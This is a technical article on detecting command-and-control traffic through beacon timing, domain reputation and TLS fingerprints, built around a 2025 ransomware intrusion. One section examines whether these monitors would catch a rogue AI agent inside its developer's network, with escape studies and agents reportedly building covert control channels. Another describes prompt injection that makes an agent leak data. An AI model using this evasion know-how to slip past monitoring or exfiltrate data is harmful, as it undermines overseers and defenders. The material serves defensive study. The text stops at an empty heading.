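# Command-and-control traffic as a way to detect human hackers and AI agents

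## Remote control of a hacked computer and what defenders can see of it

Command and control (C2) is the communication an attacker uses to direct compromised machines and receive results from them. Someone who breaks into a company's network from another country has to send commands and receive results remotely, usually over the internet, and defenders find intruders partly by looking for that traffic. The method and most of its vocabulary come from dealing with human attackers. Whether it also works against an AI system that attacks from inside the computers of the company that built it is a newer question, and the answer depends on how both kinds of attack run.

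### One intrusion, from foothold to theft

In July 2025 someone at an unnamed organization searched Bing for ManageEngine OpManager, a network monitoring tool, and landed on a lookalike site. An IT administrator ran the downloaded installer, which installed both the real product and Bumblebee, a loader (a small program whose main job is to fetch other programs). The DFIR Report, a group of incident analysts, made the case public in August 2025 in *Flash Alert* (2025) and later reconstructed it in detail in *From Bing Search to Ransomware*.

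Bumblebee was the attackers' first implant, meaning software that carries out an attacker's commands on a compromised machine. It immediately began looking up domain names that it had generated by formula, each made of 14 random-looking characters followed by .org. Several of the names didn't exist, but two did, and Bumblebee connected to the servers behind them on port 443, which ordinary encrypted web traffic uses. The servers, domains and any online accounts that implants contact make up the attackers' callback infrastructure.

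About five hours later, Bumblebee fetched a second implant, built with AdaptixC2, an open-source framework that its developers meant for legitimate security testing. Bumblebee injected the implant into a renamed copy of the Windows address book program. The implant then sent beacons, which are repeated check-ins for commands. At each check-in, the implant connects to the attacker's server, and the server's reply carries a command if one is waiting. The implant runs the command and sends the output back in a later message. The first commands were routine: `systeminfo` to describe the machine, `whoami /groups` to list the account's rights, and `nltest /dclist:` to find the domain controllers, which are the servers that hold an organization's accounts and passwords.

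With that map, the attackers created two administrator accounts disguised as backup accounts and used one to reach a domain controller through Windows' built-in remote desktop. They copied the password database. They also installed RustDesk, an ordinary remote-support program, on two servers as another way in. On the third day they opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection from the domain controller to their own server. The tunnel forwarded any traffic that reached a chosen port on that server to the remote desktop service inside the network. Shortly afterwards, about 2.5 gigabytes of data went from the network to the same server.

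The main exfiltration, or unauthorized transfer of data out of the network, came about 39 hours after the foothold. The attackers used FileZilla, a common file-transfer program, to send about 77 gigabytes from a file server to a machine in Ukraine, in two sessions of about four and a half hours each. About 44 hours after the foothold, they began encrypting the organization's servers with Akira ransomware.

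### Why the implant calls out

Bumblebee, AdaptixC2 and the SSH tunnel all opened their connections from inside the victim's network because organizations usually set their firewalls, the devices that decide which traffic may pass between networks, to restrict outgoing traffic less than incoming traffic. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), published by the US standards institute NIST, explains that they do this because most let their staff use a wide range of services on millions of outside machines. The guidelines still recommend default-deny, a rule that blocks every connection not expressly allowed, for traffic in both directions.

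A typical "stateful" firewall records each permitted connection that an inside machine starts, then lets later packets through in both directions if they match the record. It therefore blocks an attacker who tries to connect from outside, but if an implant makes a permitted connection out, the firewall lets in the reply, which can contain a command. Address translation, which lets many inside machines share one public address, also gives attackers a reason to have the implant connect first, since an outside machine normally can't start a connection to a machine behind it.

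The NIST guidelines are old, but they apply well to the 2025 case. A file server seldom has a good reason to hold an SSH session open for hours with an unfamiliar machine in Ukraine, yet the firewall's rules didn't block it. A strict default-deny policy on egress, the traffic leaving a network, would have blocked the session.

Lockheed Martin's *Cyber Kill Chain* lists seven steps that an adversary must complete to reach a goal, and C2 is the sixth. In the 2011 paper behind the model, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin wrote that compromised hosts must typically "beacon outbound to an Internet controller server". They added that the malware of advanced, patient groups especially needs a person to steer it by hand. An AI might do this steering instead of a person.

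### Where this sits in ATT&CK

Defenders mostly describe such behaviour using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The catalogue groups methods ("techniques") by the goals they serve ("tactics"). Two tactics concern traffic that leaves a network. *Command and Control* (C2) covers attempts to communicate with compromised systems in order to control them, and *Exfiltration* covers the theft of data, whether over the C2 channel or a separate one. The security company Palo Alto Networks distinguishes the two by direction, describing C2 as a covert two-way channel and exfiltration as a one-way transfer outward.

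The Bumblebee case uses both tactics, and five of its steps match entries in the catalogue closely.

| Step in the July 2025 case | What left the network | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee looks for its servers | Lookups of generated domain names, several of which fail | Domain Generation Algorithms (C2) |
| AdaptixC2 checks in | Web requests to a single address | Web Protocols (C2) |
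| Attackers return through RustDesk | A remote-support session | Remote Desktop Software (C2) |
| Attackers reach the domain controller's desktop | An SSH connection with remote desktop traffic inside it | Protocol Tunneling (C2) |
| Attackers copy the file server | About 77 GB over an encrypted file-transfer protocol | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol |

The C2 page lists 18 techniques, and an attacker can do without any one of them. For example, the attacker can use a fixed address instead of generated domains, hide messages in a popular web service that staff already use, or even carry them on a USB stick. But the attacker can't easily drop the whole tactic as long as a person outside has to decide what the implant does next.

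### What a defender can record

Connection logs are the simplest record. They show which machine contacted which address, on what port, when, for how long, and how many bytes went each way. In the July 2025 case, the open-source network monitor Zeek produced these logs, and The DFIR Report used them to give the length of each FileZilla session to the second and its size to the byte.

Before making most connections, a computer queries the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into addresses. DNS logs record the names it looks up, including those that have no address. Defenders can spot a machine that looks up one nonsense name after another, even if it never makes a connection.

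Encryption hides the content of a session but leaves other information visible. The FileZilla transfers were encrypted, yet the Zeek log contained the name and version of the software at both ends, because SSH programs send these details before encryption starts. TLS, the encryption used on the web, begins with a similar exchange, in which the machine that starts the connection lists the options it supports and the server chooses from them. The list or the server's response often reveals which software sent it, and analysts call such a pattern a TLS fingerprint.

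Host logs come from the machines themselves and record which program started which, the text of commands, logins, and access to shared files. In this case, only host logs could show that the "address book" was running someone else's code, or link the outbound connections to that program.

Official guidance recommends the same mix. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies which logs to prioritize. The list, as printed in Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023), includes DNS queries and responses, process creation, and active connections to other hosts. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance from several governments' cyber agencies on what to collect in a central log system, starts with logs from security software on individual machines, followed by logs from network devices.

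Logs are useful only if someone acts on them. In the July 2025 intrusion, the ransomware ran even though logs captured nearly every step of the attack.

### What makes a good detection surface

A detection surface is activity that an attacker can hardly avoid and that a defender can observe and tell apart from normal activity. Activity can have some of these three properties without having the others.

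The activity has to be *unavoidable*. If attackers can easily skip it, a defender who watches for it catches only the careless ones. Bumblebee's generated domains don't meet this requirement, though they are an excellent clue when they appear.

It has to be *rare* in normal use, or the alarms will bury the people who answer them. RustDesk is weak on this count in any organization whose support staff use remote-desktop tools. Rarity also depends on which program is doing the talking. Palo Alto Networks describes a fake copy of GitHub's desktop program, spread through advertisements in August 2025, that contacted servers the genuine program had never contacted. Many of the company's detection rules have this form, an unusual program connecting to an unusual destination. (The company sells the product that contains those rules, and its article gives no error rates for them.)

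The traffic also has to be *observed*, which means that it passes a point the defender watches. Outbound traffic is more likely to do so because most networks, as Scarfone and Hoffman note, are built as a tree, with a single path to the outside that branches within. A firewall naturally goes where the branching starts, and traffic between inside machines often never passes that point. When the attackers went from server to server by remote desktop, a monitor at the edge of the network would have missed most of that traffic.

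In theory, C2 with an outside server does well on all three criteria. The attacker needs it, it goes to places the organization has no business with, and it leaves through the network's main internet connection. It is weakest on rarity, because attackers work hard to make the traffic look ordinary. Much of detection, such as timing statistics on beacons, aims to distinguish C2 from ordinary traffic.

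### AI agents and the argument under test

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and it runs on inference servers, which are machines with specialized chips. A separate program, the orchestration layer, sends the model its task and a record of events so far. The model returns either text or a tool call, such as a command to run. The orchestration layer runs the command, commonly in a sandbox (an isolated environment for the agent's code), then adds the output to the record and sends everything back for the next step. These exchanges with the model are called inference traffic. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) consider inference traffic the most reliable place to look at present.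 This traffic crosses the internet if a company runs an agent on its own machines but rents the model from a cloud provider. If the model's developer runs all the parts itself, the traffic may never leave the developer's network.

So the best-placed AI attacker might also produce the least C2 traffic. *AI malware; frankencomputing; and Poolside's big cluster*, an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI, describes prototype malware that uses a language model already on the victim's computer. Its makers wanted to get rid of beaconing, and the prototype is a step towards malware with no C2 server. Bollinger and colleagues argue more broadly that outsiders can see less of an agent as its parts move from the cloud to local machines. Both cases differ from an attack inside an AI developer's own network, where the developer can put monitors anywhere it likes. The prototype attacks a stranger's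 computer, and Bollinger and colleagues ask what the public can see.

Set out in steps, the argument about an AI inside its developer's network runs as follows.

1. Defenders catch intruders because intruders must contact an external controller, a person or program outside the defended network that directs the intrusion.
2. That contact crosses a boundary that the defenders watch.
3. An AI that runs on its developer's own computers has no external controller.
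4. Therefore, when such an AI is the intruder, this detection surface disappears.

People in the security industry often make an even stronger claim than the first premise. Graylog's *Select and Ingest High-Value Log Sources*, part of the documentation for a logging product, says that every cyberattack communicates over the network at some point, whether for C2, for exfiltration or to move between machines. But movement between machines can stay entirely inside the network, so even if Graylog is right, the second premise doesn't follow.

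Critics point out that defenders also catch intruders by other signs, and that some control traffic crosses the network boundary unnoticed. They add that an agent without a human operator may still build its own control channel. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) discusses the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents reportedly built one across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes.

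## Beaconing and how regular check-ins are detected

An implant that beacons contacts its server, waits for a set time called the sleep interval, and then contacts the server again. The operator usually also sets the jitter, a percentage by which the implant randomly varies each wait. An implant with a 60-second sleep and 20% jitter might wait between 48 and 72 seconds.

Black Hills Information Security's *Detecting Malware Beacons With Zeek and RITA* describes this symmetrical version of jitter. Cobalt Strike, a commercial framework for simulated attacks that criminals also use, only shortens the wait. With a 40-second sleep and 25% jitter, it waits between 30 and 40 seconds, according to Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day*. *Malware Beaconing Detection with Jupyter Notebooks* (Hofbauer, 2023) gives a range of sleep times from a few seconds to days.

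Jitter came out of an arms race. Early frameworks such as Metasploit simply held one connection open, and defenders learned to look for connections that lasted for days. Attackers then moved to short connections at a fixed interval, which had a flaw of its own: over three days a 30-second sleep produces 8,640 connections, all 30 seconds apart, and no person browses like that. Jitter blurred the rhythm. (An attacker who goes back to one permanently open connection escapes timing analysis altogether, since a single connection has no intervals to measure. The reverse SSH tunnel in the July 2025 intrusion was of this type, and catching it takes a separate check on how long connections last.)

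### From a connection log to a ranked list

A typical detector starts from a connection log such as Zeek's. It groups the entries by source and destination, so all connections from one internal machine to one external address form a single series. It then subtracts each start time from the next to get the intervals between connections.

Active Countermeasures, which maintains an open-source beacon detector called RITA, has a training exercise in which students look for beaconing by hand. The machine in the exercise contacts one server about once a second. The first few intervals are 1.075, 1.084, 1.079 and 1.070 seconds, but a later one is 0.094 seconds. Real series contain many such outliers, even when the implant has no jitter.

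Next, the detector measures how far the intervals spread around their average. The usual measure is the standard deviation, but 7 seconds of spread means something different for a one-minute beacon than for a one-day beacon. Dividing by the mean removes the problem and gives the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

If the 60-second beacon with 20% jitter is equally likely to wait any time between 48 and 72 seconds, its intervals follow a uniform distribution. The standard deviation is the width of that range divided by √12, or 24 ÷ 3.46, which is about 6.9 seconds. The coefficient of variation is therefore 6.9 ÷ 60, or about 0.12. Connections that arrive independently at random, averaging one a minute, form a Poisson process. The intervals between them follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so their coefficient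 of variation is 1. Human browsing often has an even higher coefficient, because loading a page sets off a burst of requests and the person then stops to read it.

Uniform jitter can't close that gap. Even at 100%, with waits anywhere between 0 and 120 seconds, the coefficient only rises to 0.58.

The weakness of the standard deviation is that a few odd values can ruin it. If someone closes a laptop overnight, the beacon's series gains one interval of ten hours. RITA therefore uses two measures that mostly ignore outliers. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the intervals from their own median. Bowley skewness measures symmetry, using the quartiles Q1, Q2 and Q3, which cut the sorted intervals into four equal groups:

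Bowley skewness = (Q1 + Q3 − 2 × Q2) ÷ (Q3 − Q1)

The result is 0 if the two quartiles are equally far from the median and positive if the upper quartile is farther away. The theoretical values for connections that average one a minute are as follows.

| Pattern | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Median absolute deviation | Bowley skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s, jitter 20% either way | 6.9 s | 0.12 | 6 s | 0 |
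| 60 s, jitter 50% either way | 17.3 s | 0.29 | 15 s | 0 |
| 60 s, jitter 100% either way | 34.6 s | 0.58 | 30 s | 0 |
| Random (Poisson) arrivals | 60 s | 1 | 28.9 s | 0.26 |

At full jitter, the median absolute deviation doesn't help distinguish the beacon from random traffic, because the beacon's value of 30 seconds is slightly higher than random traffic's. Skewness still separates the two, which is a good reason to use both measures.

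A detector can also look for regular packet sizes. Most check-ins find no command waiting, so the same short request gets the same short reply. In the training exercise, 108,319 of 108,858 connections had exactly the same size. Some attackers vary the size too. Mancini (2026), in *Why Modern C2 Detection Requires Behavioral Modeling, Not Decryption*, points out that the attack framework Sliver always varies the size of its messages. But Active Countermeasures' *Measuring Data Jitter Using RCR* describes traffic from another framework, Merlin, whose sizes were spread so evenly, without clusters or gaps, that the analysts found it suspicious for that reason alone.

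The detector then filters out known harmless software and ranks what remains. An analyst works down the list from the top, checking which program made the connections and who runs the destination.

### RITA's score

RITA turns these measures into a score between 0 and 1 for each pair of addresses. According to Hofbauer's thesis, older versions combined Bowley skewness and the median absolute deviation with the number of connections and how small the data was. *Analysis Overview*, Active Countermeasures' documentation for AC-Hunter, a commercial product built on RITA, describes the current formula. It gives equal weight to the regularity of the intervals, the consistency of the data sizes, the consistency of the connections' durations, and the shape of a histogram of the connections. A pair needs at least four connections to qualify. AC-Hunter then adds points for other warning signs, such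 as a destination that few machines on the network contact.

The training exercise includes output from an older version of RITA that shows how little outliers affect the robust measures. One pair had only 25 connections, most of them 1,800 seconds apart. Its longest and shortest intervals differed by more than 11 hours, yet RITA recorded zero skewness and zero dispersion and gave the pair a score of 0.833. The once-a-second series scored 1, the maximum. An ordinary program checking for updates could easily connect every half hour, so a score of 0.833 is weak evidence of malice.

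Active Countermeasures also ran Cobalt Strike in a lab with different settings and published the recordings. With a 30-second sleep and no jitter, the company expected 2,880 connections in a day and observed 2,859 at exactly that interval. With 25% jitter, the waits fell between 22 and 30 seconds, as predicted. In that test, RITA rated three of about 100 connections Critical, including the beacon.

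The tests also covered redirectors, relay servers between the implant and the attacker's real server. If an implant alternates between two redirectors, each receives beacons at twice the usual interval. If it picks one at random each time, the intervals to each redirector cluster near 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and each cluster is about half as large as the one before. This lopsided pattern is a problem for a tool that looks for symmetry within each pair of addresses.

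### Elastic's rule and the search for repeating patterns

Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, described a different method in *Identifying Beaconing Malware Using Elastic* (2023). It groups traffic by machine and program instead of by machine and destination, so the series stays together when malware rotates between servers. It then divides a stretch of time, six hours by default, into equal buckets and counts the connections in each. This avoids calculating the intervals between connections, which would require putting every connection in order, a slow process when a large company's logs are spread across many machines.

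A fast beacon checks in several times per bucket, and the counts hardly change from one bucket to the next. Elastic measures this with the relative variance, which is the variance of the counts divided by their mean. Random arrivals give a value of 1, while the 60-second beacon with 20% jitter, counted in five-minute buckets, gives roughly 0.05.

Slow beacons need a different test because most buckets are empty. Suppose an implant checks in every 30 minutes and the buckets are five minutes long. The counts are then 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0... Autocorrelation compares this series with a copy of itself shifted in time. The copy matches the original when shifted by six buckets, so the autocorrelation is close to 1. At shifts of one to five buckets, it is about −0.2. Elastic tries all the shifts and keeps the one with the highest autocorrelation, which also gives the implant's sleep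 time. The method can also find more complicated rhythms, such as two connections close together followed by a long gap.

Jitter pushes some check-ins into neighbouring buckets. Elastic's method models this effect and corrects for it, provided the jitter isn't too large. Timing errors also add up if the implant starts each wait from its last check-in. In the 60-second example, the typical error after 19 check-ins is 6.9 × √19, or about 30 seconds. That is half a cycle, so the original rhythm no longer predicts when the next check-in will come. The interval statistics avoid this problem because they measure each wait separately.

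Fourier methods have a similar strength and weakness. A Fourier transform breaks a series of counts into waves of different frequencies, and a beacon appears as a spike at its own frequency. *Security in Process* (2019) describes detectors that use such spikes to find malware on office networks. It adds that these detectors don't suit industrial networks, where periodic traffic is normal because machines poll sensors all day. *Malicious Overtones* (2019) applies the transform to successive shorter stretches of time, which smooths out some of the jitter.

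Elastic's framework awards one point each for regular timing, steady outgoing data sizes and steady incoming data sizes. The two size tests use the coefficient of variation, applied to bytes instead of intervals. Elastic's detection rule *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity* raises a low-severity alert, with a risk score of 21, when the framework marks a program as beaconing and the program isn't on a list of exceptions. A stricter rule, *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity with High Confidence*, requires all three points.

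In Elastic's own tests, the framework flagged three kinds of malware. Emotet, which beaconed slowly and with high jitter, was the hardest to detect, and the framework caught it by the steady size of its outgoing messages. Elastic still recommends the framework as a way to narrow a search, not as a detection method on its own.

### Longer sleeps and wider jitter

All these tests need repeated check-ins, and the attacker controls how many there are. The table shows the number of check-ins for four sleep intervals, ignoring jitter.

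| Sleep | Check-ins in 6 hours | Check-ins in a day | Time for 10 check-ins | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4,320 | 17,280 | under a minute | about 8 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 360 | 1,440 | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | 6 | 24 | 10 hours | about 4 days |
| 1 day | 1 at most | 1 | 10 days | over 3 months |

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents polled every five seconds, which gives a detector ample data within minutes. Elastic's six-hour window is too short to detect a beacon that checks in once a day. A daily beacon also takes four days to reach AC-Hunter's minimum of four connections, and AC-Hunter imports its logs one day at a time. Beacon Huntress, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, looks for groups of similar intervals, and the example settings in CMU SEI's *Algorithms Used Within Beacon Huntress* require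 at least 10 connections.

The number of check-ins a detector needs rises steeply with jitter. A rough calculation compares two explanations for a series, a beacon whose intervals vary uniformly by up to a fraction *j* either side of the average, and random arrivals at the same average rate. Each interval from a real beacon multiplies the odds in favour of "beacon" by about *e* ÷ 2*j*, where *e* is 2.718. That factor is 6.8 at 20% jitter, 2.7 at 50% and only 1.36 at 100%. If one pair in 100,000 is malicious, the detector has to multiply the odds by 100,000 to reach an even chance. That takes about 6 intervals at 20% jitter, 12 at 50% and 38 at 100%. With a one-hour sleep, 38 intervals take more than a day and a half.

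These figures are the best case because they assume that the detector has been given the average rate and the type of jitter, and that all innocent traffic arrives at random, which is far from true. They still fit the results in *Malicious Overtones*, where a trained classifier generally needed about 10 connections when jitter was below 25%, and between 10 and 100 when it was higher. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) also concludes that jitter weakens the rhythm without removing it, so detectors should use the whole distribution of intervals rather than look for a fixed period.

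Smoothing the histogram of intervals between check-ins also helps. When Active Countermeasures raised Cobalt Strike's sleep from 30 to 300 seconds, the histogram changed from a bell shape into isolated peaks. RITA still gave it the maximum score because it averages neighbouring values before scoring the shape.

Long gaps between check-ins also slow the attacker down. An implant that sleeps for a day can't receive a new command until it wakes, so the operator waits a day between seeing one result and acting on it. The attackers in July 2025 went from their first foothold to encrypting servers in about 44 hours. With one check-in a day, they would have had perhaps two exchanges with the implant. Long sleeps therefore suit an attacker who is keeping a way back in, while someone who is actively exploring a network will usually want much shorter ones.

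### A thousand false alarms for ten true ones

Suppose a large organization's network has a million source-destination pairs in a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of malicious pairs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would flag about 1,000 harmless pairs that day, along with 9 or 10 malicious ones.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

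Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. If each takes an analyst ten minutes, the day's alerts take about 167 hours. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add half a true alert a day without reducing the thousand false ones.

People who look only at the 95% and the 0.1% commit the base-rate fallacy by ignoring how rarely the thing they are looking for occurs. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in 2000, and the problem has constrained the field since. It is particularly severe for beacon detection because harmless programs beacon too.

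An update checker contacts its maker's server on a timer, asks whether there is a new version, and nearly always gets the same short "no". Telemetry, the automatic reporting of how a program or machine is running, sends small messages of similar size at regular intervals. From the outside, either looks just like an implant with no commands waiting. Some update checkers even add a random delay, so that millions of machines don't all contact the server at once, and that is jitter by another name. Mancini gives two more examples, security software that reports to its management server and a stock ticker that refreshes. He estimates that alerting on every beacon can produce hundreds of alerts a day in a company. (Mancini works for Vectra AI, which sells a competing method.)

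A software updater that causes a false alert usually causes the same one every day, so once an analyst has identified the updater, an exception can silence the alert permanently. The arithmetic above is too pessimistic in this respect, because it treats false alerts as random. Elastic's rule contains several dozen such exceptions, including ones for Outlook, Teams, Adobe's Creative Cloud, Grammarly, three Linux package managers and Elastic's own monitoring programs.

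Exceptions also give attackers places to hide. Elastic's list includes `rundll32.exe`, a Windows program that runs code from other files, and `curl.exe`, a general tool for transferring data. When Elastic tested its framework on logs from an intrusion by Nobelium, the group behind the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, it caught `rundll32.exe` beaconing. The ordinary rule would now ignore that program. The high-confidence rule's query has no such list, so it could still catch a beacon from `rundll32.exe` if the beacon scored all three points. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) argues that exceptions generally tend to pile up in collections of detection rules and stay there.

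A safer exception would specify both the program and its destination, since the genuine Outlook should rarely contact an unknown server. The timing test would then depend on knowing which destinations are trustworthy.

### How detectors do in tests

Published error rates for beacon detectors mostly come from laboratory traffic, and two recent evaluations show how much that matters.

Alageel and Maffeis (2025), in *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries*, tested a detector called EarlyCrow on malware from advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that stay in a network for months. They assume that beaconing alone isn't enough to catch such groups. They found that the malware left longer gaps between packets than legitimate traffic did, but that some ordinary browsing looked similar. EarlyCrow therefore summarizes everything that passes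 between two machines, including failed web requests, domain lookups and encryption settings. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the summaries.

On malware it hadn't seen in training, EarlyCrow reached an F1 score of about 93%, averaged over the classes of traffic, with a false-positive rate of 0.74%. F1 combines the share of malicious cases a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. When the malware encrypted its traffic, EarlyCrow did about as well, while the best earlier system scored about 60%.

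Those are good results for a hard problem, but they don't carry over to a real network. Among a million pairs a day, a false-positive rate of 0.74% means 7,400 false alerts. If 10 of those pairs were malicious and the detection rate was 95%, the F1 score for the malicious class would drop from the nineties to about 0.3%, because malicious traffic is so much rarer than in the test set. Alageel and Maffeis also based their features on only the first 15 minutes of each connection, the longest run their malware sandbox allowed. An implant that sleeps for an hour would check in only once in that time, so the recording wouldn't show how regular its check-ins are.

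In the second evaluation, *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) tested whether security tools would mistake the traffic of legitimate AI agents for C2. The agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Each tool call over a network is a web request, and a working agent sends many of them at machine speed. Sohail wrote a program that imitated eleven patterns of traffic: human browsing, routine automated polling, two C2 beacons and seven kinds of agent. Each pattern ran five times, for 60 seconds each time, under three conditions that differed in how much of the content the monitoring tools could read.

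RITA gave every pattern a score of 0.0, so it raised no false alarms on the harmless traffic but missed both simulated C2 beacons every time. Suricata, an intrusion detector that compares traffic with known signatures, also produced no C2 alerts, even with more than 44,000 rules loaded. It raised a few other alerts because the traffic generator had left out a header.

Sohail explains the missed beacons as an artefact. Each run produced fewer than 12 entries in the connection log, too few for RITA to calculate stable statistics, so it returned zero. This happened even with the faster beacon, which sent about 10 requests a second, presumably because the log counts connections and many requests shared one. Sohail treats the zeros for the agents as a real blind spot, arguing that the time a model takes to think varies a lot and produces lopsided intervals that RITA doesn't look for.

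That conclusion is stronger than the data support. One of the agent patterns was strictly periodic, so lopsided intervals can't explain its zero. With the settings given in the paper, the pattern that imitated thinking time had an average gap of about five seconds, so a one-minute run contains only about 12 calls. RITA may have had too little data there as well. To settle the question, someone would have to repeat the test over a full day, with the agents' traffic mixed into normal office traffic.

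The simulated traffic is unrealistic on the harmless side too. Real networks have forgotten programs, devices that contact their manufacturers, and old staff scripts, which cause most of the trouble with false alarms. Mancini describes how Vectra avoids part of this problem by training its model first on large amounts of unlabelled traffic and then on C2 samples from both an attack laboratory and real attacks. He reports that the model has found many real intrusions without excessive noise, but he gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so a buyer can't do the arithmetic above for it.

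Sohail's threat model includes an attack that better timing statistics wouldn't detect. In it, an attacker plants instructions in a document that a company's own agent reads, and the agent then leaks data through its normal tool calls. The connections come from an approved program at their usual pace, and only their content is unusual.

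## Callback destinations and stolen data

Timing analysis needs many connections, but a single connection can expose an attacker if it goes to a suspicious destination or sends out too much data. Defenders use the destination to find callback infrastructure and the byte counts to find exfiltration.

### Young domains and bad reputations

Attackers often register domains specifically for an attack, so a domain's age is a clue. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security products. At least five products had flagged each domain. Mashood and Nabeel judged that attackers had registered 89.3% of the domains themselves and had taken over the rest from legitimate owners. The median age of the domains attackers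 had registered was 60 days when VirusTotal first recorded them. About 30% were less than a week old, and 7.4% were less than a day old.

These figures cover phishing and fraud as well as C2, and they understate the age of attackers' domains. The study counted every domain at least three years old as a hijacked legitimate one, so it would misclassify an attacker's domain that had sat unused for three years.

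Spamhaus, an organization that publishes blocklists, lists new domains for 24 hours because legitimate owners rarely put a domain to use that soon. A company can block everything on the list with little disruption, but an attacker can wait a day before using a new domain. Blocking new domains for longer would also block many harmless sites. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) counted nearly 85 million domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com. By mid-May 2026, 10% of them were on blocklists, and Interisle estimates that criminals may have bought 20%, which would still leave four in five harmless.

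Reputation services score domains and addresses by their past behaviour, which helps only if someone has already seen the attacker use them. Infoblox, which sells DNS security, found that 95% of threat-related domains each appeared in only one customer's network, according to Scoop's *Infoblox Unveils 2025 DNS Threat Landscape Report*. A shared blocklist would have come too late for most of those customers. A defender can instead check whether any machine in the organization has contacted the domain before. Palo Alto Networks combines this rarity check with the domain's age, and describes newly registered domains as an easy clue that attackers still leave surprisingly often.

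### Names made by formula

Bumblebee, the loader in the July 2025 intrusion, looked up domains that it had generated by formula. The attacker runs the same formula, often with the date as an input, to get the same list without communicating with the malware. The attacker registers one or two of the domains, and the malware works through the list until one responds. If defenders block that domain, the attacker registers another.

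Defenders who have extracted the formula from the malware can predict the names too. But MITRE's *Dynamic Resolution* (2020) notes that the formula can produce thousands a day, too many to register in advance.

The technique leaves a trail of failed lookups. If a formula produces 1,000 names and the attacker has registered two, an implant that tries them in random order will fail about 333 times on average before it finds one. The names also often look odd, though some formulas join dictionary words, as in MITRE's example cityjulydish.net.

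Classifiers that judge a domain by its name alone become less accurate as they age. For *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) collected 149 million domain names generated by 148 malware families and 49 million names of popular sites. They trained a model on names from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on each later year.

| Test year | Generated names missed | Legitimate names wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
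| 2020 | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2023 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.7% | 9.7% |

The false alarms rose more than the misses because legitimate naming habits changed too. One false alarm was jgpnis, an abbreviation for the public transport company of the Serbian city of Niš. In a separate test of identifying malware families, the model recognized only 41% of Bumblebee's names, while a simpler version that processed names only as word fragments recognized 84%.

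The model flags almost one in ten legitimate domain names, so no company could block domains based on its output alone. A flag would be much stronger evidence if the same machine also produced a burst of failed lookups. Lee and colleagues deliberately left out failed lookups because many networks don't collect that data reliably.

### Addresses that change every few minutes

An attacker can also keep one domain but constantly change the address behind it, a technique called fast flux. According to *Fast Flux* (2025), an advisory from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, a typical fast-flux domain changes address every three to five minutes. By the time a defender blocks one address, the domain points to another. The addresses usually belong to hijacked machines that relay the traffic.

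DNS answers carry a time-to-live, which sets how long other servers may reuse them. Fast flux needs a very short time-to-live, and its addresses are usually spread across many countries. Content delivery networks, which serve popular websites from machines close to their visitors, also use short times and many addresses. NSA therefore recommends keeping a list of expected delivery networks to avoid blocking them by mistake. Because a fast-flux domain stays the same while its addresses change, blocking the domain name works better than trying to block each address.

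### TLS fingerprints

Attackers can easily replace domains and addresses, but they seldom rewrite the part of an implant that handles encryption, so defenders can recognize the implant by its TLS fingerprint. JA3, an older fingerprinting method, condenses several options from the implant's opening message, in the order they appear, into a short code. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) gives the example of a single JA3 value that linked many samples of the Dyre malware, a link that holds even if the addresses, domains and certificates change.

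JA3 stopped working reliably in 2023, when Google made Chrome shuffle its extensions, which are optional items in the opening message. Sixteen extensions can appear in about 21 trillion orders, and each order gives a different JA3 value.

JA4, the successor that Althouse describes in *JA4+* (2024), sorts the list first and splits the fingerprint into three parts. In one of Chrome's fingerprints, the first part is `t13d1516h2`, which stands for TLS 1.3 over an ordinary TCP connection to a named site, with 15 encryption methods, 16 extensions and the HTTP/2 web protocol. The second part condenses the encryption methods, and the third part mainly condenses the extensions. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, found a scanner that kept changing its one encryption method. This changed only the second part of the fingerprint, so GreyNoise tracked the scanner by the other two.

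The fingerprint identifies software but can't show what someone is using it for. In Althouse's list of examples, the attack framework Sliver and the phishing tool Evilginx share the middle part of their fingerprints. Both are written in the programming language Go and probably use its standard encryption library, as many harmless programs do. Sohail tested how security tools respond to AI agents' traffic and found that his simulated agents' JA3 value clearly belonged to a program and not a browser. A public database of malicious fingerprints had no entry for that value.

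Fingerprints also change when developers update their software, about once a year by Althouse's estimate. One program can have several fingerprints, as *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found with AI tools that browse the web. Fingerprints are most useful for spotting a mismatch, such as a program named after Chrome that opens connections the way a Python script does.

### Sinkholes

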